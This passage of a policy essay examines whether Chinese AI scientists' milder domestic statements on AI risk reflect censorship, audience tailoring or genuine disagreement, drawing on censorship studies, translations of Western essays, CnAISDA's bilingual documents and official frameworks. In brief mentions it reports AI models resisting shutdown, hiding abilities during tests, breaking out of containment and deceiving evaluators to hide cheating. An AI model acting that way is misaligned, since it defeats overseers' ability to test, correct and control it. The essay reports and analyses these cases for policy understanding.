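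Two of the events are fairly close to the subject of AI risk. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour that the iodine in salt protected people from radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. Censors removed posts about the rush at one of the highest rates in the study, though it wasn't political. They removed posts about China suspending its own nuclear programme at one of the lowest rates. People could discuss a dangerous technology, and even the government's decision to pause it, but not the salt rush that followed the accident.

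If censors still worked this way, a professor who warned that AI might escape human control would be fairly safe, because the warning doesn't call on readers to act together. Collecting Chinese signatures for a ban on superintelligence without official backing would be riskier, because it is much closer to what the censors looked for in 2011. This could explain why People's Daily didn't mention Zeng's support for the October 2025 statement. But he explained both of the letters he signed in 2023 to Chinese readers at the time, so it was evidently possible to mention signing a letter then.

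A real accident may be harder to discuss than human extinction, because it involves victims, angry customers and an identifiable manufacturer. Vivian Wang reported in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) that crashes involving autonomous driving had attracted wide attention online, "only for posts to be censored." She gives this one sentence, without an example or a date, and doesn't say how many posts were deleted or on whose orders. King and colleagues saw something similar after a subway crash in Shanghai in September 2011, when censors made most of their deletions within a day.

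Their findings need some care fifteen years later, because they studied blog and forum posts, mostly by ordinary people, from before Xi came to power. They could not observe self-censorship or posts that software blocked before they appeared, and they thought that violence, threats and the resulting self-censorship were probably the most important things they had missed. Some recent deletions also fit their theory badly. Yaqiu Wang writes that censors have removed articles asking whether China is becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world, and others warning that AI will lower the quality of creative work. Neither subject is likely to start a protest. Either censors have widened their concerns since 2011, or the rule always had more exceptions than the averages suggest.

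### Saying what one does not believe

King and colleagues could not count what people decided not to write. Research on preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view one does not hold, comes a little closer to measuring self-censorship. But someone who lies to the neighbours about politics will probably lie to a pollster too.

A list experiment is a way round this. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in one group see three harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other group does the same with a fourth, sensitive statement added, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Because the groups are alike on average, any difference between their average counts must come from the extra statement. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.5, about 70 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement,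 though nobody can tell which ones.

Two online surveys in 2020, each of about 2,000 people selected to resemble the census population, used both direct questions and list questions. About 94 percent of respondents said they supported Xi's leadership when asked directly, but the estimate from the list questions was between 65 and 70 percent. The list results also suggested that nearly 40 percent of people would stay away from a protest because they feared repression.

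Other researchers have found much less. An earlier list experiment, which *Making the List* calls pioneering, was part of a face-to-face national survey in 2012–13 and found only 4 percentage points more distrust than direct questions did. Face-to-face interviews may hide some of the difference, because people sometimes count the items on their fingers in front of the interviewer. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) looks for fear by comparing how often people answer "don't know" or refuse to answer when asked about the regime with how often they do so when asked harmless political questions. It also cites experiments in which Chinese citizens were no more likely to give politically correct answers when told that the Communist Party was connected with the survey.

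Even the largest of these gaps is hard to apply to the scientists. The surveys asked ordinary citizens about the party, and everybody knows what answer the party wants. It is much less clear what answer it wants about AI risk. A scientist can repeat that development and *anquan* deserve equal weight, then talk mostly about either one. When the approved answer is vague, scientists have less reason to lie, and any who did lie could be exaggerating or downplaying their concern. Logogram suspects that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety for status, which would mean that they exaggerate their concern.

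The five signatories also seem to have withheld their views rather than falsified them, since none of them denied the danger.

The surveys are more relevant to public opinion. In a KPMG poll of 47 countries, cited by both The New York Times and Yaqiu Wang, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Wang warns against taking this enthusiasm at face value because the state controls information in China. The caution seems right, but the poll asked about a technology, not the leadership, and people in China openly complain about AI fraud and lost jobs, so some of the difference is probably real. The New York Times also attributes it to free chatbots, useful services and the memory of decades in which new technology made life better.

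### What editors cut from Western essays

With a Chinese scientist's speech, we usually have only the published version and must guess at what went missing. With a translated essay we can check. This makes Calvin Duff's *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) the most useful evidence on what Chinese editors think they must remove. Duff is a British diplomat on sabbatical who did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four essays, all of which predict superintelligent AI within a few years:

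- "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to stay ahead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project (13 articles).
- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think states could deter one another from building superintelligence (six articles).
- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a story about a race between the United States and China (more than 20 articles).
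- "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who lists the main dangers of powerful AI and counts the Chinese Communist Party among them (more than 20 articles).

In 85 percent of the sources, the writers took no position on the essay. They passed on the warnings about AI faithfully, and often with some excitement. But only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The figure was 60 percent for "AI 2027", which is hard to retell without China, and 18 percent for Amodei's essay.

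Some cuts were very precise. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay. It kept his general argument that authoritarian governments could misuse AI but cut the paragraph that singled out the party as a threat. A headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, cut everything about China from the timeline of "AI 2027".

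Duff thinks individual writers and editors made these choices without instructions from the state, since the original essays are freely available and some sources dealt with China openly. He also allows that they may have made them because readers of technology news care more about technology than geopolitics.

Chinese editors would probably have cut the discussion of AI escaping human control from these texts if they had thought the subject was forbidden, but they left it in. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and Duff estimates that coverage of each of the two most popular essays probably reached over a million readers in total. He also found that a prominent Chinese commentary on the Sanders event, which several sites carried, stressed existential risk and the idea of an international treaty. So at least part of the Capitol Hill discussion that Zeng and Xue joined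 reached readers in China.

Duff could only study articles that were still online, so his 61 would not include any that censors had already removed. He did not compare Chinese summaries with those from other countries, such as Brazil, which might also skip the parts about Chinese politics. Neutrality is a safe choice for a cautious editor. The warnings also came from foreigners, so a Chinese writer who summarises Amodei can always attribute the opinions to him, while a Chinese scientist who gives the same warning has to defend it as their own.

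### The official line on loss of control

What a cautious person leaves out depends on what the leadership has already said. Chinese officials have talked about losing control of AI since at least 2023, and more directly since the start of 2026. Several of the statements below come from a collection by MIRI, whose staff picked them to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they aren't a guide to how often officials say such things.

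- **July 2023.** Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. Zeng gave his warning about extinction at the same meeting.
- **September 2024.** TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the text with the passage about AI that might copy itself and seek power.
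- **January 2025.** Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition among countries would produce a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores.
- **April 2025.** The Politburo held the study session on AI at which Zheng Nanning gave his briefing.
- **September 2025.** TC260 released the second version of its framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw in it growing concern about loss of control and about people misusing open-source models.
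- **Early 2026.** Xi told a meeting of party leaders that China must not let AI "spiral out of control", as The New York Times reported in March.
- **May 2026.** The cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. They told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.
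- **July 2026.** Xi told the World AI Conference that AI must always remain under human control, and that the faster it advances, the more promptly governments must improve measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控). The overseas edition of People's Daily printed the speech the next day.
- **September 2026.** TC260 released the third version.

Xi, like the ambassador, compared AI to a horse in his speech, but in a friendlier way. He called it a thousand-*li* horse, the legendary steed that covers hundreds of kilometres in a day, and said China wanted it to run both fast and steadily.

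TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further than Xi in describing the danger. It says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people need to be vigilant about whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Zheng said something close to this on his one slide about safety in 2025. As MIRI notes, the framework also covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities during tests and broke out of containment. Yet in its principles, the framework promises to give development and *anquan* equal weight, and in the same sentence calls innovation and development the "first task" (第一要务).

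By the summer of 2026, then, a Chinese scientist who warned of losing control of AI was agreeing with the president. Censorship is a poor explanation for anyone who avoided the subject after that. It is a better one for earlier years, when such language came mainly from diplomats and technical committees and a speaker could not be sure how the leadership would receive it. But if fear of censorship had been the main restraint, the scientists' statements in Chinese should have become stronger as the official line did. Zeng's did. Zhang Ya-Qin's moved the other way, from existential risk in 2024 to a more measured account of deceptive models in 2025. (Whether the scientists followed the official line or helped to create it is a separate question.)

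Experts may also doubt that the official line will last. The Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as alternating between control and growth, depending on the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy. An expert who expects policy to shift back towards growth has reason to keep using the development-and-security formula, even in a year when the president is warning about loss of control.

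### What was still unsayable in late 2026

The topics that Yaqiu Wang describes as off limits have more to do with the state than with AI itself. Her clearest example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019. More recently, Lao warned that big-data surveillance and a proposed national identity system for internet users would greatly expand the state's power over people's lives. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her.

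Articles that urged the government to let people use foreign AI tools also disappeared. Complaints about fraud and job losses survived, especially when writers presented them as a matter of responsible governance. Wang's examples include a widely discussed court ruling that a company could not dismiss an employee because AI had taken over his job. But she finds no organised pressure. China has no independent trade unions, digital rights groups or public-interest lawyers to turn such complaints into a campaign against the state and the technology companies.

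None of the deletions that she or The New York Times describes involved a scientist who had warned about loss of control or extinction. This is weak evidence, because neither was looking for such cases and both could easily have missed a quiet deletion. But it fits what Duff found in the translated essays, where editors kept warnings about AI but removed those about the party. It also fits the Chinese version of the Oxford statement, in which the threat to "existing institutions" became a threat to "social mechanisms".

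The signed statements contain little that a censor applying this rule would want to remove. The IDAIS participants never accuse the Chinese government of recklessness or mention surveillance. This may be one reason Tsinghua could publish the statements in full. These omissions could also reflect self-censorship before the signing, when participants chose subjects for a text that the Chinese participants would have to defend at home. Comparing the signed text with the Chinese lecture cannot reveal this, because the sensitive subject would be missing from both.

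Senior officials also have other dangers in mind when they say *anquan*. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks of AI in an official magazine, and AI escaping human control was not among them. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, a Hong Kong news report, summarises the list. The first risk was to political security, from hostile forces that use faked videos and automated accounts to spread rumours. The others were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare.

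According to the South Korean news site OhmyNews, TC260 listed threats to ideological security and American-style export controls in the same document as models that cheated in tests and refused to shut down. A scientist can therefore talk about loss of control without contradicting anybody, but that risk has to compete for attention with dangers that powerful ministries care about more.

Warnings are easiest to publish when the example is foreign. On 28 September 2026 the broadcaster in Qingzhou, a small city in Shandong province, posted *面对AI"越界" 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) ("When AI crosses the line, how can countries guard the boundary together?"). It retold the OpenAI breakout, including how the agents deceived the people evaluating them and tried to hide their cheating. The subject was hardly taboo if a local station could cover it. But the company was American, and the treatment of posts about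 self-driving crashes gives some reason to doubt that a Chinese company's agents would have been covered the same way.

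## The explanation from tailoring the message to the audience

People also leave out points they think won't persuade their listeners. This is called audience tailoring, and unlike self-censorship, it doesn't require fear. Speakers adapt their emphasis and wording to the listeners, but their own beliefs stay the same. A scientist who wants money for safety research might talk to an economic planner about reliable products and to colleagues at Oxford about human extinction, and be sincere both times.

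The Chinese listeners with the most power over AI are officials who want growth. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Singaporean news report, Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate is about whether it could threaten humanity. A scientist who begins with extinction contradicts these officials, but can offer to help them by beginning with an accident that could ruin a promising industry. Participants at IDAIS meetings already discuss extinction, so they don't need this gentler introduction.

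### How China got an AI safety body

CnAISDA is the best-documented example, because its founders had to explain the same organisation to both audiences. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They describe Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who use their standing and contacts to get an idea into government policy.

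A few Chinese technical experts were worried about catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s. They got an opportunity in November 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain. Some of the Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. At a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark raised the possibility.

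A month later, the party leadership gave them official wording they could use. In the decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, it called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. It did not say which dangers it meant, so people with very different worries could cite the decision. The official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, but a senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in People's Daily that the goal required research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

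Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute. That September, Zeng showed a United Nations audience a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The design chosen was a network, so the government did not have to choose between rivals. Its founders launched it in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI Action Summit, with eight member institutions. One of them, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI risk. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent the development side.

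CnAISDA represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes and gives established experts a stronger position from which to advise the government. To do both jobs well, its members have to convince foreigners that they take catastrophic risks seriously and convince Chinese officials that safety will not hold back China's growth. Because the same few people do both, they have a practical reason to describe AI risk differently to each audience.

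Their work on company pledges shows what this can achieve. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, only one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed a set of international safety commitments. That December a Chinese industry alliance published its own version, and 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, found that the Chinese commitments closely mirrored the Seoul ones. Large companies that had stayed out of the international pledge were willing to sign something similar from a domestic body. (Signing is the easy part, and Elmgren and colleagues also found that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul pledge had fulfilled it.)

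### One body in two languages

The body's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before *anquan*, while its English name puts safety first. Singer and colleagues consider the naming "clearly strategic" because the Chinese version echoes the development-and-security formula and the English one resembles the names of foreign safety institutes. Fu's centre, Tsinghua CISS, published Chinese and English accounts of her Paris remarks on the same web page. The order of the two terms differs between the accounts, but her reasons for having a network are the same.

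Two longer documents allow a closer comparison. One is the initiative that CnAISDA presented at its Paris launch, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in full. The other is a set of seven safety commitments from July 2025, which the Chinese security site Secrss reprinted in both languages.

| | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | "Development and *anquan* research network" | "Safety and Development Association" |
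| Paris initiative: what countries want to cooperate on | AI development and *anquan* governance | AI safety and governance |
| Paris initiative: the gravest dangers | Early warning about systems that may bring catastrophic or existential risks | Early warning *thresholds* for such systems |
| Paris initiative: information | Making and spreading false information | Manipulation of public opinion, and disinformation |
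| July 2025 commitments: whose trust self-discipline earns | Society's | The international community's |
| July 2025 commitments: purpose of *anquan* | To safeguard high-quality development | To support high-quality development |

Changing "society" to "the international community" is simple tailoring, since each version addresses the pledge to its own readers. The extra "development" in the Chinese initiative also fits this explanation. But both versions of the initiative mention existential risk, so CnAISDA did not reserve the term for foreign readers. The English version is also more enthusiastic about AI in one place, where it has "tremendous opportunities" and the Chinese has "new opportunities".

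The two documents differ more from each other than either does from its translation. The scientists' initiative deals with existential risk in both languages. The commitments, written for companies, include a promise to study the abuse of frontier systems in high-risk settings but do not mention loss of control in either language. The purpose of a text and who has to sign it seem to affect its content more than its language does.

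The order of the two words is less reliable evidence than it looks. When CnAISDA held a public forum in Shanghai in July 2025, CGTN's *Live* (2025), the state broadcaster's English announcement, gave the theme as "AI Development and Security", so foreign viewers got both the domestic order and the word "security". Xue's institute at Tsinghua used both orders in its English report of the Paris launch. Some of this inconsistency is probably carelessness. An English name that begins with safety shows how the founders wanted foreign institutes to see them, but it is weak evidence of what any of them believes.

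How CnAISDA generally describes itself to the two audiences is also hard to compare, because it has addressed so little to the Chinese public. When DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) examined its website just before the launch, the site was only in English and described CnAISDA as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with research institutions around the world. Elmgren and colleagues found that the site still had no Chinese version that October, and that CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own.

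### The wrong message in Paris

Yao sounded more alarmed in Shanghai than in Paris, the opposite of what we would see if the scientists simply gave each audience what it expected. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. According to Singer and colleagues, he added that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", whether because of the machines or malicious people.

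Seven months later he spoke at the CnAISDA launch. The Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports that he praised DeepSeek's low-cost models, mentioned "many risks and challenges" and called for a favourable environment for AI's development. The organisers wrote this summary and may have softened his remarks, but they did not avoid the subject of extinction, since they reported Tegmark's warning at the same event about "extreme, existential risks" from uncontrolled systems.

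The other Chinese speakers were no more alarming. Xue presented the new body as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, the government's own policy. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, said that attention to security should create good conditions for innovation and not become an excuse for sacrificing development. If speakers tailored their message to the audience, Shen would be expected to say this to officials in Beijing, but he said it to an audience in Paris.

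The online audience and a change in the summit's mood might explain this. More than 150 people registered to attend, but over 140,000 watched online, through outlets that included the Chinese platforms Weibo and ifeng. The speakers were therefore addressing foreign experts in the room and probably a much larger Chinese audience online. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, written by someone who attended several side events, reports that many Chinese participants thought the summit had moved from safety towards development and innovation. A speaker who wanted to appeal to them would have talked about development too.

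Both explanations are plausible, but they show how easily the tailoring account can fit any result. We could have explained alarm in Paris as tailoring for foreigners, and we can also explain the calm as tailoring for foreigners who have lost interest, or for Chinese viewers online. The account is only useful if we decide who the audience is and what it wants to hear before looking at what the speaker said.

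### Whether the foreign message is the tailored one

The scientists could be sincere at home and adjust their message abroad, the reverse of the assumption so far. Those who privately think extinction is a remote possibility might sign dramatic statements because doing so brings them invitations and prestige, gives China a place in international talks, or encourages American companies to slow down.

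Singer and colleagues come closest to this suspicion, but they direct it at the government. They think the party backs CnAISDA mainly as a "passport" to global discussions. They point out that the body has no power to test Chinese models and imposes no requirements on Chinese companies, and that the leadership's immediate priority is growth.

The timing of CnAISDA's launch supports this explanation. In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. According to DigiChina, China was not among the network's ten founding members, although individual Chinese experts attended some sessions. CnAISDA appeared less than three months later. Geopolitechs reports that the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the network as an American effort to standardise model testing within the West, and so create rules that excluded China.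 A country that sees itself as excluded has good reason to set up a safety body, regardless of how worried its scientists are.

Elmgren and colleagues asked in October 2025 whether CnAISDA was a serious commitment or "mostly talk", and concluded that it had so far taken little substantive action on global risks. They noted that DeepSeek and some others were missing from the second round of company commitments in July 2025. A commenter on the article called this "highly misleading", arguing that the second round was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just published accounts of how they were carrying out the first. If the commenter is right, the companies' absence is not evidence for "mostly talk", but CnAISDA's lack of staff and budget still is.

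Singer and colleagues do not extend their suspicion to the scientists. They write that CnAISDA gives legitimacy to the experts' "authentic concern", and the history they recount offers some support, since Chinese experts were worried before there was any safety institute they could have hoped to join. The interviews are less helpful, because any Chinese expert who talked to Carnegie's researchers was talking to a foreign audience. But a government can use sincere people for its own purposes, so evidence about why Beijing supports CnAISDA does little to explain why Yao signs statements.

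One suspicion is that the scientists themselves talk about AI risk to gain prestige. Logogram suspects this of some latecomers to the subject, though speeches that nobody promoted in English would have earned little prestige abroad. Prestige would also have been a weaker motive after early 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and Washington lost much of its interest in safety institutes. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Fu still signed the IDAIS statement from Shanghai that July. But their scientific community was still interested in the subject, so they may have gained some standing by signing.

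None of these writers accuses the scientists of trying to slow American companies down, though the argument for that accusation is simple. A country that is behind gains if the leader stops to run tests, and signing a warning requires almost no sacrifice. Some of Fu's remarks in Paris fit this argument, because her version of safety would have suited DeepSeek better than OpenAI. She defended open-source models, which many Chinese companies publish, and said that the completely opaque models of some large companies were more worrying. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, though he agreed that openness made problems easier to find.

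The signed statements fit this explanation badly. The registration demanded at Oxford and the biological safeguards requested in London would both apply to open models, so they would heavily affect Chinese companies. Someone who only wanted to hold back the Americans would have written about closed models and huge data centres. Tsinghua AIR also publicised the London statement in China, which someone with that aim would hardly have done.

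State media's use of the warnings doesn't fit this theory either. Xinhua left the scientific societies' warnings about self-replication and escape out of its English report. An agency that wanted to frighten foreigners into a pause would have led with them.

### What people say in private

Private conversations should help test this explanation, because nobody in them is speaking for publication. In April 2026 three Americans, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing talking about loss of control. Their paper, *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), describes formal presentations at two forums, followed by meals, side meetings and private discussions with researchers, officials and people from industry. They write that some of the most substantive conversations took place outside the formal sessions, and they concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue between the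 two countries.

They do not report what any Chinese counterpart said about loss of control. Their account shows that Chinese officials and researchers were willing to discuss the subject in private, but not whether they found it more or less frightening than they say in public. The three also used the account to argue that Americans needed to take part in such meetings, and published it days before the summit between Trump and Xi in May. Elmgren co-wrote the Carnegie study, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

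The Chinese organisers of another private event were more forthcoming. In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed-door evening in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that Yao named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as the main categories of risk from the most advanced systems. Xue's institute posted this account on its website four days after the event, so Yao's remarks were evidently not secret. In his July 2025 interview Yao had attributed the worry about loss of control to other experts, but now he named it as a risk himself.

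Geopolitechs gives a better sense of how Chinese participants talk about persuasion. It draws on public and private remarks in Paris and reports that some of them thought the safety debate might cool. In their view, scientists would keep studying the risks but would need stronger evidence that existential dangers were imminent or already occurring to persuade the public and policymakers. People who think this could well talk less about extinction at home without having become less worried. However, the remarks are anonymous and second-hand, and they date from 2025.

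A frank private conversation with a foreigner does not go through an editor, but a Chinese host may still want to please or impress the guest. Meetings among Chinese experts would be more revealing. In May 2026, Fu's centre brought together more than ten experts, some from the army's National Defense University, to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI and the room for cooperation with the United States. CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026) shows that Chinese experts discuss AI risk among themselves, but the announcement had an English version, and a topic that includes American cooperation is never purely domestic.

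### When tailoring misleads

Scientists everywhere tailor their message to the audience. A climate scientist talks to farmers about rainfall and to a finance ministry about the cost of floods. Jack Clark used his airbag comparison to present safety to Congress as a condition of commercial success, much as Yao and Xue are said to do in Beijing. The Americans who went to China in April tailored their message too. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, drew on Confucian as well as Western ideas to argue for restraint. Back home, he and his colleagues assured American readers that working with China on shared risks "is not a concession".

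Some messages need very little adjustment. Xiao Qian (2026) argued in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* that China and the United States were beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. Fu's centre, where Xiao is deputy director, published the article in Chinese as *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the United States should jointly advance AI safety"), with the English original beneath it, so readers could compare the two.

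Tailoring becomes misleading when listeners would decide differently if they knew what the speaker had left out. "Safety supports development" fairly summarizes the view of someone who wants better testing and fewer accidents, but not the view of someone who thinks certain systems should not be built at all, because an official could accept it and still approve those systems. Zeng stated a preference for a slower pace in People's Daily, so an official who reads him can at least see that safety may mean giving up some development. But he did not say there that he wants to stop superintelligence, so the official cannot tell how much he would give up.

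Zhang Ya-Qin's editorial of late 2025 is a harder case. In it, Zhang warned about deceptive models but left out the red lines he had endorsed that July, so an official who read it might reasonably think he had no particular rule in mind.

Foreign readers can be misled as well. CnAISDA has no authority to promise that China will restrain its own companies. But readers may naturally conclude that China is ready to do so, because CnAISDA says it represents China and its best-known members have signed warnings about human extinction.

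## The explanation from real differences of view

The milder statements may be sincere. A scientist who signed an IDAIS statement may hold a milder view than the one it expresses, or Chinese readers may mostly hear from scientists who did not sign and who worry less. Showing the first would take evidence from that scientist's own words. The second is about the whole profession, and it could be true even if every signatory says the same thing at home and abroad.

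### Signing more than one believes

Scientists can sign a consensus statement despite private doubts. The Oxford participants wrote that AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, which a person could honestly sign whether they put the chance at 1 percent or 50 percent. Geoffrey Hinton has given a figure of 10 to 20 percent, but Zeng Yi, who sided with such warnings on Capitol Hill, gave no number. Without numbers, it is hard to tell which signatories are frightened and which merely think the danger deserves attention.

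Zhang Ya-Qin signed the IDAIS text, which calls for a third of the budget to go to research on risk, but his own figure is 10 percent. This is the best evidence that a signatory wants less than he signed for, but it shows a disagreement about the budget, not about the danger. Similarly, Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 pause letter but later preferred stronger defences to slower progress. Neither has said that he signed something he did not believe.

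Zeng differs from the statements more in substance than in degree. According to Pekingnology's transcript, he told Sanders that a catastrophe does not require superintelligence. He said that today's systems process information without understanding it, and that people who misjudge them could already suffer catastrophic harm. He also disagreed with another panellist, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who feared that superintelligent machines might treat people as people treat animals. Zeng took hope from the same comparison, saying that if people learned to treat animals better, they could teach machines to do likewise, and humans, AI minds and other living things could share a "symbiotic society".

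Zeng sounds optimistic in those passages, which he addressed to Americans, but at the same event he also called for superintelligence to be stopped. He therefore does not share his hopes only with Chinese audiences, and they do not show that he takes the danger lightly.

### The scientists who did not sign

The second claim has better evidence. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety, while Gao Wen described AGI as a distant possibility (Sheehan, 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*). All three spoke at the same event under the same government, so neither censorship nor the audience easily explains their disagreement.

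Gao is at least as well connected as the signatories. He directs a major AI laboratory, and as of 2024 he was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. His name is not on any of the first four IDAIS lists. Yet he co-wrote a 2021 paper, apparently the same one that Huang worked on, which warned that an AI able to improve itself would by default bring catastrophe. Gao seems to think the danger is serious but far away, which would let him sound alarmed in a journal and relaxed at a conference without changing his mind.

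Zhu Songchun, who publishes in English as Song-Chun Zhu, holds views further from the signatories'. He taught in the United States for many years and now heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. According to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he told the state broadcaster CGTN that most people in companies who talk about AGI have not researched it deeply and use the term to raise money. He had earlier, in Chinese, called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". CGTN broadcasts to foreigners, so Zhu is roughly as dismissive of the excitement when speaking to them as he is at home.

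Daniel Fu (2025) cites many more doubters in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people generalise from isolated successes and promise too much. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned provinces against rushing into AI and ending up with overcapacity and bad debts. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the cyberspace regulator, said that large models were still some way from being real tools of production. Fu lists Yao and Zeng under social risks, as the people worried about existential danger and machines more intelligent than humans.

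These doubters say that today's models are weaker than the publicity suggests, which makes a takeover seem remote, but none of them says that AI could never threaten humanity. The closest to a dismissal are Wang Weilian's attack on singularity theory in 2015 and Liang Zheng's remark in 2023 that people need not worry too much. A search found no prominent Chinese scientist who had publicly refused to sign an international warning. The closest case is a company, DeepSeek. Elmgren and colleagues noted that it was missing from the second round of Chinese safety commitments, but that absence is disputed.

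The claim that doubters get more attention in the Chinese media is also unproven, because proving it would require a count of who appears where. Wasil and Durgin described an "influential minority" of worried scholars, which fits the second claim, but they did not count the scholars who were not worried. In 2026, People's Daily published long interviews with Zeng and Xue Lan, who both signed.

### Falling behind as a danger

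Chinese scholars and policy advisers often repeat an old party phrase, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Here "security" (*anquan*) means national security. If China depends on foreign AI, it is vulnerable to whoever controls the supply, however careful its own laboratories are. Slow development also has an economic cost. Daniel Fu quotes an economist, Ji Mo, who thinks growth from AI could partly offset the ageing of China's population. People who hold this view think pausing development is also risky, and want anyone who proposes a pause to account for the harm it would do.

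In a January 2025 interview for an online outlet run by the state-owned China News Service (Yuan 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*), Zhu said that Americans present data, computing power and chips as barriers that no other country can cross. He argued that people elsewhere then lose confidence and invest cautiously, so capital flows to the United States and the gap widens. He wanted China to stop following foreign ideas about AI and develop its own.

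The weakness of the party phrase is that it treats standing still as dangerous without specifying how fast is fast enough. An American could use it just as well to justify speeding up. It also applies better to some dangers than to others. Strong domestic AI might protect China from an embargo or a cyberattack, but it would not obviously protect anyone from a system that nobody could control. Xue had that danger in mind when he told Americans that if one country is not safe, none is.

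### Present harms and applied AI

Even before ChatGPT, Zhang Bo called the faults of AI "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern", in Logogram's translation. He separates deliberate misuse (滥用) from accidents (误用) because they need different remedies. He wants laws and public scrutiny to deal with misuse. For accidents, he wants rigorous testing, supervision from research through to use, and plans for repairing the damage. All of these measures could start now, without a theory of superintelligence.

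The engineer Wu Hequan has similar priorities. China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) excerpts an interview he gave to a Chinese economic newspaper. The headline sounds like an IDAIS statement, but Wu starts with models that invent facts, do not understand the physical world and do poorly at practical work in factories. He wants people in charge because the machines are not good enough, whereas the IDAIS participants fear machines that are too capable.

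A state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control but gave the problem a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. This is a real and respectable difference of view, since regulators have limited time and fraud already has victims. But ranking risks by how soon they are likely will put any unprecedented disaster near the bottom, however large. The ranking also depends on a forecast, and by September 2026 China's own national framework said that AI was showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate.

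Other people think the frightening scenarios come from a race to build AGI, and that China is not in that race. If AI is used for things like hospital chatbots and delivery robots, on this view, the relevant dangers are bad advice and lost jobs. The New York Times describes Chinese companies as concentrating on practical uses while many American ones pursue AGI. In August 2025 the government published a plan for AI to reach more than 70 percent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said in 2023 that building one foundation model after another wasted resources, and that developers should build applications on a few of them.

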